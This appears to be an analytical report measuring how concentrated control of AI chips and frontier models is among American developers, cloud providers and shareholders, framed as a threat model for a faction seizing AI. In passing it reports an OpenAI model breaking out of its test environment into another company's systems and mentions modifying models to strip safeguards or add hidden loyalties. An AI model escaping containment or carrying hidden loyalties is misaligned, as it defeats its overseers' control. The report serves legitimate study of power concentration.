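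Neither list has a separate entry for government agencies, so an index built from these data cannot show how much computing power the government directs. Some of the AMD chips that Epoch AI leaves in its "Other" category were designed mainly for scientific computing, for example at US national laboratories.

The gap is even wider among users. Epoch AI roughly estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes three months. On that estimate, the five developers had the use of about 38 per cent. If installation took longer, the world total would be smaller and their share larger. The rest served Google's cloud customers, recommendation systems, less advanced language-model developers, and models for images, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, but Epoch AI does not know how much computing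 power those have.

The same five estimates give very different indices when measured against different totals:

| Denominator | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers alone | 6.1 | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Rough stock in the United States | 11.5 | 630 | 16 |
| Rough stock running in the world | 16 | 325 | 31 |

The second and third rows assume that every unlisted user is tiny, so any large one would raise their values. The American row uses 72 per cent of the world's stock as its denominator (explained below) and assumes that all of the five developers' chips are in the United States. Both assumptions are rough, but the choice of denominator changes the results far more than any error they are likely to cause.

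The world total is the least useful of the three for judging the danger of a domestic takeover, because it counts a data centre in Shanghai as a check on a faction in Washington. The narrowest total leaves out too much, because other computing power in the country could also matter. A cluster that ranks advertisements could run a language model if its owner had a capable one and some reason to resist. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the strongest of them six to seven months behind closed models at hacking in October 2026. A good index would therefore give both the narrow and the national figures.

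### Where the chips stand

The national figure can only be rough because no public dataset combines who owns the chips with where they are. Epoch AI's ownership data give one worldwide total for each company, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Its separate survey of large data centres records locations but covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises a database of chip imports built from customs records and launched in October 2026. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a report for a Taiwanese news site, 何 (2026) put the American share of new computing power at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures do not show who holds the chips within each country.

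Comparing the two datasets suggests that it matters whether chips are counted by location or by owner. If 72 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country had 14.4 million. The seven American owners had about 15.7 million, so even if they owned every chip in the country, they would have kept more than a million abroad. The errors in both estimates are large enough that the true figure could be well above or below that.

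Which chips to count depends on how a faction would seize them. Soldiers can occupy a data centre in Texas regardless of who owns it, but not one in Norway. An executive can control both through the company's own systems. A measure of exposure to force should therefore count chips by location, and a measure of exposure to insiders should count them by the company in charge.

### Published indices for other layers

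Akimitsu calculated or collected HHIs for the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to models. Several appear to contradict the figures above.

| What the shares measure | Date | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by developer | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services, by provider | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
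| High-bandwidth memory, by maker | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by firm | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips, by maker | July 2026 | 10,000 | 1 |

These indices describe world markets or, for usage, the traffic of one platform, so none is an index for the United States. Akimitsu also keeps small participants in the denominator but leaves their squared shares out of the sum, so each value is a lower bound. The calculation for the five developers instead leaves everyone else out entirely. Applying Akimitsu's method to the five developers, with the world as the denominator, gives the 325 in the earlier table, which is lower than any of these indices.

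The figure for models released is low because it counts models regardless of size. A modest model counts as much as one that took a hundred thousand chips to train, and a developer's strongest model doesn't count at all if the developer keeps it internal. The sample for 2025 contains 164 models, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. That is a much wider group than the few models at the very top, so an effective number of 20 is weak evidence of how many developers could give a faction a decisive advantage. When Akimitsu groups the models by country, the index rises to about 5,500 for the first seven months of 2026, but that measures concentration across countries rather than within one.

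The usage index covers only one platform, OpenRouter, and includes foreign developers. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to many different models, and no model developer had as much as a fifth of its traffic. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 per cent and American developers for 33 per cent. Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform, not a census. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and ministries with their own contracts. Removing the foreign developers would also triple each American developer's share and multiply its contribution to the HHI by nine. An American developer with 10 per cent of all traffic adds 100 points to the published index but would add about 900 to an index of American developers alone.

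The cloud index measures revenue, which Akimitsu labels a proxy for installed computing power. That revenue includes ordinary storage and web hosting, and the index leaves out Meta, which owned more than two million H100-equivalents but had no cloud business. The seven owners of AI chips have an HHI of about 1,270 when measured against the world total, close to the cloud's 1,410. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are prominent in both indices, but the two figures are close partly by chance, since the indices measure different things.

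Equipment makers have the highest values. Three companies supply all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about concentration focuses on the wrong layer. He is right about the risk of a blockade or a shortage. A faction that wants to use AI inside the United States would gain much less from these firms, because ASML can withhold new machines but cannot control a data centre that is already running.

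### Changes since December 2025

The estimates for the five developers stop at the end of 2025, and the industry has grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026. By the median estimates, no developer had that much in total in December 2025.

Leases have also moved computing power between developers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second site. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's own developers still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, because the second site was growing quickly. Google arranged to rent roughly another 280,000 from SpaceX, starting in October.

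The Colossus 1 lease alone would raise the December HHI among users from 2,219 to about 2,350. Under the US guidelines, a merger that raised the HHI this much in a market this concentrated would be presumed harmful. The ownership index would not change, because the lease did not change who owns the chips.

The HHI can stay almost the same while developers' shares of computing power change a lot. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If their computing power grew at the same rates during 2026, and the other three developers tripled theirs, as the world as a whole did in 2025, Anthropic would draw level with DeepMind, but the HHI would fall by only three points, to 2,216. This calculation is an illustration, not an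 estimate.

### What a national index should state

A published index should name the quantity it measures, such as chips owned, computing power available to a developer, or use of the developer's models. It should also state the unit, which can change the shares as well as the totals. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's computing power was 74 per cent of OpenAI's in gigawatts and 68 per cent in H100-equivalents. Its cloud spending for the year was 42 per cent of OpenAI's.

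The H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models. Running them depends more on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a newer measure that accounts for these factors, compared with 2.6-fold in H100-equivalents. Developers with newer chips would probably have larger shares by the newer measure.

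The denominator should come with a list of who is in it, an estimate of what is missing, and a rule for the unnamed remainder. The date given should be the date of the data, because a figure published in September 2026 may describe December 2025. For the error range, the best method would be to run Epoch AI's published models repeatedly for all developers together and calculate the HHI from each run, because combining the separate intervals ignores errors that the estimates share. Epoch AI points out that two companies' intervals can overlap simply because the total number of chips is uncertain, even when it is clear which company has more.

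In December 2025, the computing power available to the five largest American developers, in H100-equivalents, had an HHI of about 2,200 when shares were calculated from their combined total. Within the published intervals, the HHI could be as low as 2,060 or as high as 2,810. It was very roughly 630 when shares were calculated from all AI chips running in the United States, assuming the other users were small.

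## Counting the actors able to train or deploy frontier models

Counting capable actors takes less information than calculating a concentration index, which requires every actor's share. The analyst only has to decide whether each actor is above or below a threshold. The count depends heavily on the threshold, and for the United States, reasonable choices give anything from one actor to nine.

### Four choices before counting

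1. Choose the ability. Training a frontier model takes the most chips and skill. Running one at scale takes chips and a copy of the model. Modifying one, for instance to remove its safeguards or add a hidden loyalty, also takes a copy but far less computing power than training.
2. Set a cut-off, either at a fixed level or relative to the leader.
3. Decide whether to count actors that have done it or those that could. A list of past achievements never gets shorter, even if a developer has since lost its staff. A list of those with the means includes companies that may never try.
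4. Merge subsidiaries. California's AI law has a usable test, which treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Google and DeepMind then count once, as do SpaceX and SpaceXAI. Minority shareholders and cloud providers stay separate at this stage.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Twelve companies developed them, seven of them American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceXAI. Only Anthropic and xAI had models on the list trained with at least 10^26 operations.

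Even those two are uncertain. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3 is based on its hardware and training time, but the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26. Several OpenAI and Google models have no estimate, and some may also have passed 10^26. Where developers disclose little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases. It would have put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations instead of the true 0.79 × 10^25, an error large enough to add a thirteenth company to the count.

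The cut-off can also be set as a fraction of the compute used to train the largest model. Grok-3, the largest on the list, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Five American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had a model that used at least a tenth of that. Meta's only such model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training, so counting only finished models gives four developers.

More companies could train at this scale than have done. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. On these assumptions, matching it in 90 days would take some 160,000 H100-equivalents. The seven large American chip owners all had more than that at the end of 2025, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent theirs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post,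 gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations as a guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and all nine companies would have had enough chips for a run of that size too.

Chips alone don't guarantee a leading model, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4's initial training used more data than any earlier model's, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. Counting by compute would therefore have put xAI first when it had no clear lead in capability.

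### Legal definitions

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had raised this figure from $100 million to address objections to the bill. The change could reduce the number of developers counted as large even if their models' capabilities stayed the same.

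Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims no current model reaches 10^26 operations, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. If the claim were right, the law would apply only to companies with a large enough training run in progress. Outsiders can partly check this estimate of the number of companies by counting the safety frameworks that large frontier developers must publish on their websites.

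The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission and assess the risks, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A lower threshold of 10^23 helps identify general-purpose models of any kind, according to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

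The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that more than 30 companies received one, but the Commission didn't publish the full list. The count includes companies from several countries that offer general-purpose models in Europe, so it is weak evidence of how many in any one country could train a frontier model.

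The two laws also differ on unreleased models. The EU definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu points out that the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, was at that stage. In California, a developer counts as soon as it starts a large enough training run, even if it never releases the model.

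### Months behind the best model

A cut-off in months behind the frontier measures capability more directly than a compute cut-off does. It suits the argument that rivals can check one another, because that argument depends on how close they are in capability.

Published counts only approximate the number of actors in one country able to train or deploy frontier models. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight, and models usually kept that position for only a few months. These figures combine American and Chinese companies, and a cheap model can be the best at its price while being well behind the strongest. The nearest equivalent for the United States is the number of developers that had ever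 led on GPQA Diamond, which was three by April 2025.

The choice of cut-off, in months behind the frontier, matters most when it is close to the lag of downloadable models. In October 2026 that lag was six to seven months at hacking, judging by Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top downloadable model in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A five-month cut-off would count only developers with strong closed models of their own, while a seven-month cut-off would count anyone with enough chips to run a qualifying downloadable model.

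### Capacity to serve a model at scale

No standard figure defines "at scale", so the threshold here is 500,000 H100-equivalents. All five developers in Epoch AI's data had access to at least that much computing power in December 2025. Counting chip owners as well adds Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, for a total of nine. The nine couldn't all operate at that scale at once, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on chips that some of the others own.

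Raising the threshold to one million H100-equivalents reduces the count from five developers to three. Meta falls short by 4,000, although the uncertainty interval around its estimate is about a million wide. The right threshold depends on the faction's plan. Replacing a large part of the civil service with AI would take many chips, while a hacking campaign might need relatively few.

| What the actor must have done or be able to do | American actors |
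|---|---|
| Trained a model with over 10^25 operations, mid-2025 | 7 |
| Trained a model with over 10^26 operations, mid-2025 | 2 |
| Trained, or begun to train, a model with a tenth of the leader's compute, mid-2025 | 5 |
| Meet California's definition of a large frontier developer (Brookings) | 5 to 8 |
| Have led on GPQA Diamond at some time before April 2025 | 3 |
| Use at least 500,000 H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 5 |
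| Use or own at least 500,000 H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 9 |
| Use at least 1 million H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 3 |
| Direct Anthropic's Mythos models, 2026 | 1 |

### Why a fixed cut-off catches more developers every year

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose the leader's largest run grows by a factor *g* each year and another developer always manages a fraction *r* of it. That developer passes any fixed cut-off later than the leader by

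delay in years = ln(1/*r*) / ln *g*

With *g* = 5, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a fixed threshold about 17 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth reaches it after about 34 months. The count therefore grows even though neither developer has gained on the leader. A cut-off at a tenth of the leader's compute includes the first developer and excludes the second for as long as their compute relative to the leader's stays the same.

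Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast both kinds of count for released models worldwide. Their median forecasts are:

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 operations, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Over 10^26 operations, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

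The first two rows rise partly because they are cumulative, but the yearly additions also grow, from 32 models over 10^25 operations in 2026 to 48 in 2028. The 90 per cent intervals are wide: 103 to 306 for the first row in 2028, and 7 to 35 for the last.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In its conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, but the number of models above 10^26 still reaches 61 by 2030. A regulator relying on that count would think the field was growing even as control of the strongest models narrowed to one or two companies.

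Both forecasts are of the number of models, not the number of actors, and one actor can build several models. OpenAI alone built eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The totals also depend on counting rules. In its projection, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. Kumar and Manning assumed that more developers would train at the largest scale, so their forecast is not independent evidence that this will happen.

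Their method gives a useful upper limit on the number of leading developers. If the largest training run uses a share *L* of the compute used for all models that year, at most 1/*L* developers can train at that scale. GPT-3 used 46 per cent of the compute that went into the models tracked for 2020, so at most two developers could have trained at that scale. The largest model of 2024 used about 10 per cent, which raises the limit to ten developers worldwide.

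A fixed cut-off makes sense when the danger begins at a certain level of capability, and a relative one when the danger comes from outmatching everyone else.

### Who has the strongest model

A country may have many developers even though very few actors have its strongest model, so unreleased and restricted models need a separate count. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic had found that the model could discover serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and expected such abilities to spread soon. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences before that happened.

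The number of organisations with access changed several times within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Organisations with access besides Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 planned, in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 | None, after the Commerce Department's directive |
| 27 June | Mythos 5 | Over 100, all American |

The April figure combines the eleven outside launch partners Anthropic named with the more than 40 other organisations it mentioned. 9to5Mac (2026) reported the June expansion, in which each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The last figure is from The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

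None of these organisations counts as a controlling actor, because they use the model without directing it. Amazon's cloud service also offered Mythos Preview, but only to organisations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Wider access to the model still offers some protection, because a company that uses it to find and fix its own security flaws is harder for any faction to hack, including one that later captures Anthropic. Access is a much weaker check on Anthropic itself, which could withdraw the model from a partner before using it against them.

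The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already had large amounts of AI capacity, along with Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and security firms such as CrowdStrike. They closely fit the OECD's warning that selective access to the best models can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, got full access only around 10 June, two months after the launch partners. The White House had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use it.

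Later versions make "having the model" harder to define. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide. Fable 5.1 has been generally available since September 2026, but it refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes its users as "a small set of vetted organizations". A count of holders should therefore record the level of access as well as the model's name. A model that its developer has never shared has only one holder, and outsiders may not know it exists.

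### China and the United Arab Emirates

For China, the count again depends on the cut-off. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes three Chinese developers with models trained using over 10^25 operations: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. None of their models used even a tenth of Grok-3's training compute. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. By October 2026, Epoch AI was referring to China's "six leading AI firms" in a study of their revenue.

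Epoch AI groups all Chinese chip buyers into one category and has left the company-level breakdown for future work, so nobody can calculate an HHI for China from its data.

The national total still limits the number of large holders. If Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, at most two of them could have owned 500,000 each. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of 10 per cent would allow up to four. Both limits leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

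Estimating demand instead of supply doesn't make up for the missing data. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, changing one usage assumption by one percentage point changes the estimated national total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. According to the article, neither Chinese nor Western companies disclose much about business use.

The United Arab Emirates has one dominant AI group, G42, but the country's count at 10^25 operations is zero because no Emirati model is on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Saudi Arabia has a count of one because the oil company Saudi Aramco trained a model with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, though this is close enough to the cut-off that the true figure could be below it.

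A country with a count of zero can still have AI for a faction to capture, because its government can buy chips and use foreign models. If a single group runs most of them, a faction may need only that group. For such a country, the analyst should count the operators of the best models in use there, whoever trained them. This requires knowing each operator's share of the country's chips and government contracts. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't show G42's share of the chips, because Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners it leaves unnamed.

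## Correcting the count for shared owners, cloud providers and suppliers

Developers counted separately may not be independent. If one event could give a faction control of two of them, the faction has less to do than the count suggests. The counts so far merged subsidiaries with their parent companies but ignored cloud providers and minority shareholders, which link most of the leading American developers to one another.

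### Who rents from whom

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main suppliers of the computing power that OpenAI rents, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Newer agreements, most of which Epoch AI lists in its May 2026 analysis, make the suppliers overlap more:

| Developer | Own or parent company's chips | Has agreements to rent from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very few | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon |
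| Anthropic | Very few | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Most | SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Most | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | Most | None listed since 2024 |

Google supplies or has agreed to supply four of the five developers, counting its own laboratory, and rents from the fifth. The list doesn't show how much each supplier provides, so it can't be used to judge how badly losing one would hurt a developer.

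Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in November 2026 show computing commitments of $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both companies also sell AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that help them compete. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

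The lease with SpaceX has grown quickly too. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to filings compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing that quarter, so about half went to one rival. SpaceX may have supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power, because Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying it a large premium.

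SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, whose payments made up 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, more than the US government contributed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). But SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because frontier developers were short of chips. If so, SpaceX would lose much less by ending the lease than the revenue figure suggests.

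### Who owns shares in whom

Lichtenberg reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google held 13.4 per cent when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if fully converted, although a cap currently limits conversion. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought shares worth $26 billion in a private sale alongside the listing. All these companies make chips, sell memory or rent out computing power.

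Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The non-voting shares generally gain a vote when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a faction could gain votes by buying Google's shares. But it couldn't outvote the founders on most matters, even if it bought every other share.

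Google also owns shares in SpaceX. It held 6.11 per cent of the company at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026), though SpaceX's later takeover of xAI may have changed that percentage. Google's shares were worth $94.1 billion after SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares after the IPO*. A Reuters analysis published by CTV News found that Google's parent, Alphabet, was by far SpaceX's largest institutional shareholder.

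Google therefore owns one of the five developers and has a stake in two others. Treating all three as a single actor would give it 55 per cent of the five developers' computing power in December 2025. The HHI would rise from 2,219 to about 4,130, and a faction that needed half of the computing power would have to capture one actor instead of two. This calculation gives an upper limit on how much the shareholdings could concentrate control, but it is a poor estimate of their actual effect, because Google cannot vote on Anthropic's affairs and its 6 per cent of SpaceX is far from a controlling stake.

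### Cutting off and directing

A link between two companies gives a faction the use of AI only if it lets one company direct what the other's AI does. Most of the links above allow one company to deprive another of something:

| Link | Can the holder cut the developer off? | Can the holder direct the developer's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ownership of DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic | No | No |
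| Leases of computing power | Yes, by giving notice or breaking the contract | Not unless the landlord obtains the model |
| Sales of Claude through other companies' clouds | Yes, from those customers | No, but the cloud company can affect who gets access |
| Google's conditions on funding for Anthropic | From some of its money | No |

The last row refers to $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

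The SpaceX lease is the clearest case of a cut-off. When the companies announced it in May 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. The terms both companies have since described in filings are narrower. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, but not before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. It is unclear whether the contracts also include the right Musk described. Even if they do, SpaceX would get back the servers but would not get Claude.

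A cloud provider that can cut off a developer's computing power can also gain control over the developer or its model. If the provider threatens to cut off half of that computing power, the developer might agree to its demands, especially when chips are scarce and the developer has no other supplier. The provider could also steal the model, because it has physical access to the machines that hold it. Ownership records don't show how well encryption and other security measures would prevent an insider from copying the model.

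Cut-offs also weaken resistance. Under the simple rule that the side with more computing power wins, a faction that captured Google DeepMind, with 26 per cent of the five developers' total, would win if less than 35 per cent of the rest was used against it. If it could also switch off half of what the other four use, it would win unless at least 70 per cent of the remainder was used against it. The cut-off would not give the faction any extra computing power, so an index should record cut-offs separately instead of merging suppliers with their customers.

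### Tracing control through chains of owners

Shareholdings often run through several companies, so a list of direct shareholders can hide who is in charge. Abeltino and colleagues point out that shareholders without a majority can still gain influence beyond their own stake through such chains. Methods for measuring this differ in detail, but the main steps are similar:

1. List who can cast the votes in each company. If a voter is itself a company, list its voters too, and continue until each chain ends in a person, a family, a state or a foundation. These are the ultimate owners.
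2. Choose a rule for control. A common one gives anyone with more than half of the votes in a company full control of it.
3. Apply the rule along each chain. If A holds 60 per cent of B, and B holds 30 per cent of C, then A has a claim to 18 per cent of C's profits (0.6 × 0.3). But A controls B, so it directs all of B's votes, which are 30 per cent of the votes in C.
4. Add up the value of everything that each ultimate owner controls. For AI, the value could be computing power in H100-equivalents.
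5. Rank the ultimate owners and count down from the top until they reach a stated share of the total, such as 80 per cent.

The fifth step gives a threshold coalition of shareholders instead of firms. In 2018, Emiliano Brancaccio and colleagues introduced the Net Control Index, which expresses the size of that coalition as a percentage of all shareholders. A lower percentage means more concentrated control. In the best-known result of this kind, Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston traced the ownership of 43,060 transnational corporations in 2011 and found that 737 shareholders had 80 per cent of the control over the corporations' value.

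The percentage has the same weakness as the Gini coefficient, because it depends on how many small shareholders the data include. If a million people each bought one Alphabet share, the Net Control Index would fall sharply, even though the largest shareholders had gained no power. The number of shareholders in the group is safer to publish.

Counting down a ranking doesn't always find the smallest group either. Two shareholders with 30 per cent each control nothing alone under the majority rule, so both rank at the bottom, but together they control the whole company. Finding the smallest group means searching through combinations of shareholders, which belongs to the family of methods that Abeltino and colleagues call optimisation. A careless calculation also counts the same control several times when ownership forms a loop, such as when two companies own parts of each other.

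For Anthropic, a calculation based on profits would link 28 per cent of the company to Amazon and Google. A calculation based on votes would give neither of them any control and would identify the founders' company, which has just over half the votes, as the main holder. The majority rule would then credit the founders with full control, although the trust chooses most of the board. A single figure for votes cannot represent a company whose decisions are divided among several bodies.

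None of the shareholdings described here gives one of the five developers a majority of votes in another. Correcting for ownership therefore leaves the American count at five.

### A map of relationships between AI companies

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest public dataset of links between AI organisations. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news of partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents which organisations were connected, how, and in which direction. After removing rare names and duplicates, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

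Of 50 recorded relationships checked by hand, 45 were right in every detail and one had the wrong status. The other four could not be checked, mostly because the pages were no longer available.

For links between companies, they calculated each company's share of all the relationships and then the HHI. Their values, converted here to the scale from 0 to 10,000, are low:

| Type of relationship | Companies | HHI | Effective number |
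|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 200 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 120 | 83 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 250 | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 540 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 260 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 360 | 28 |

An effective number of 18 for computing and hardware does not mean that 18 companies could check one another. The index counts relationships regardless of their strength, so a trial project has the same weight as a $120 billion lease. Cen and colleagues say that shares of revenue would probably show higher concentration. They also count a relationship again for each month in which a document mentions it, which gives more weight to companies that the press follows closely. The dataset covers the whole world, and its coverage is best around the 36 developers they started from.

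They conclude that concentration rose between late 2022 and mid-2026, because the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth of companies and the effective number all increased. However, a higher effective number indicates less concentration. The results are compatible if many small companies joined the network, since newcomers with few links raise the Gini coefficient and lower the HHI. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the number of small companies grew than that links became concentrated among fewer large ones.

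The map is more useful for finding shared dependencies than for its index values. It links Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months and Anthropic and Google in 44. An algorithm that groups organisations with similar connections puts OpenAI with Microsoft and Oracle, Anthropic with Amazon and several US federal agencies, and Google and Meta in two further groups. However, 55 per cent of all links run between groups, so the groups are not self-contained rival blocs. In computing and hardware, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own group, compared with 48 for AMD in second place, so Nvidia could withhold new chips from almost everyone at once.

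Cen and colleagues also rank organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers. The US military and federal agencies rank near the bottom because they mostly buy. The government therefore appears among the most dependent actors on a map of supply contracts, even though one department was able to shut off two of Anthropic's models within hours in June 2026. Any list of links therefore needs a separate entry for legal power.

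### Two corrections for dependence

An analyst who knows that actors depend on something in common can correct the count for it. The two corrections below use invented numbers, since nobody has measured how strongly the capture of one AI developer correlates with the capture of another.

The first uses correlation. Suppose *n* equal actors each have the same chance *p* of capture, and every pair has a correlation *r*, which is 0 if their fates are independent and 1 if they always fall or escape together. The fraction of actors that fall then has the variance

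*p*(1 − *p*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

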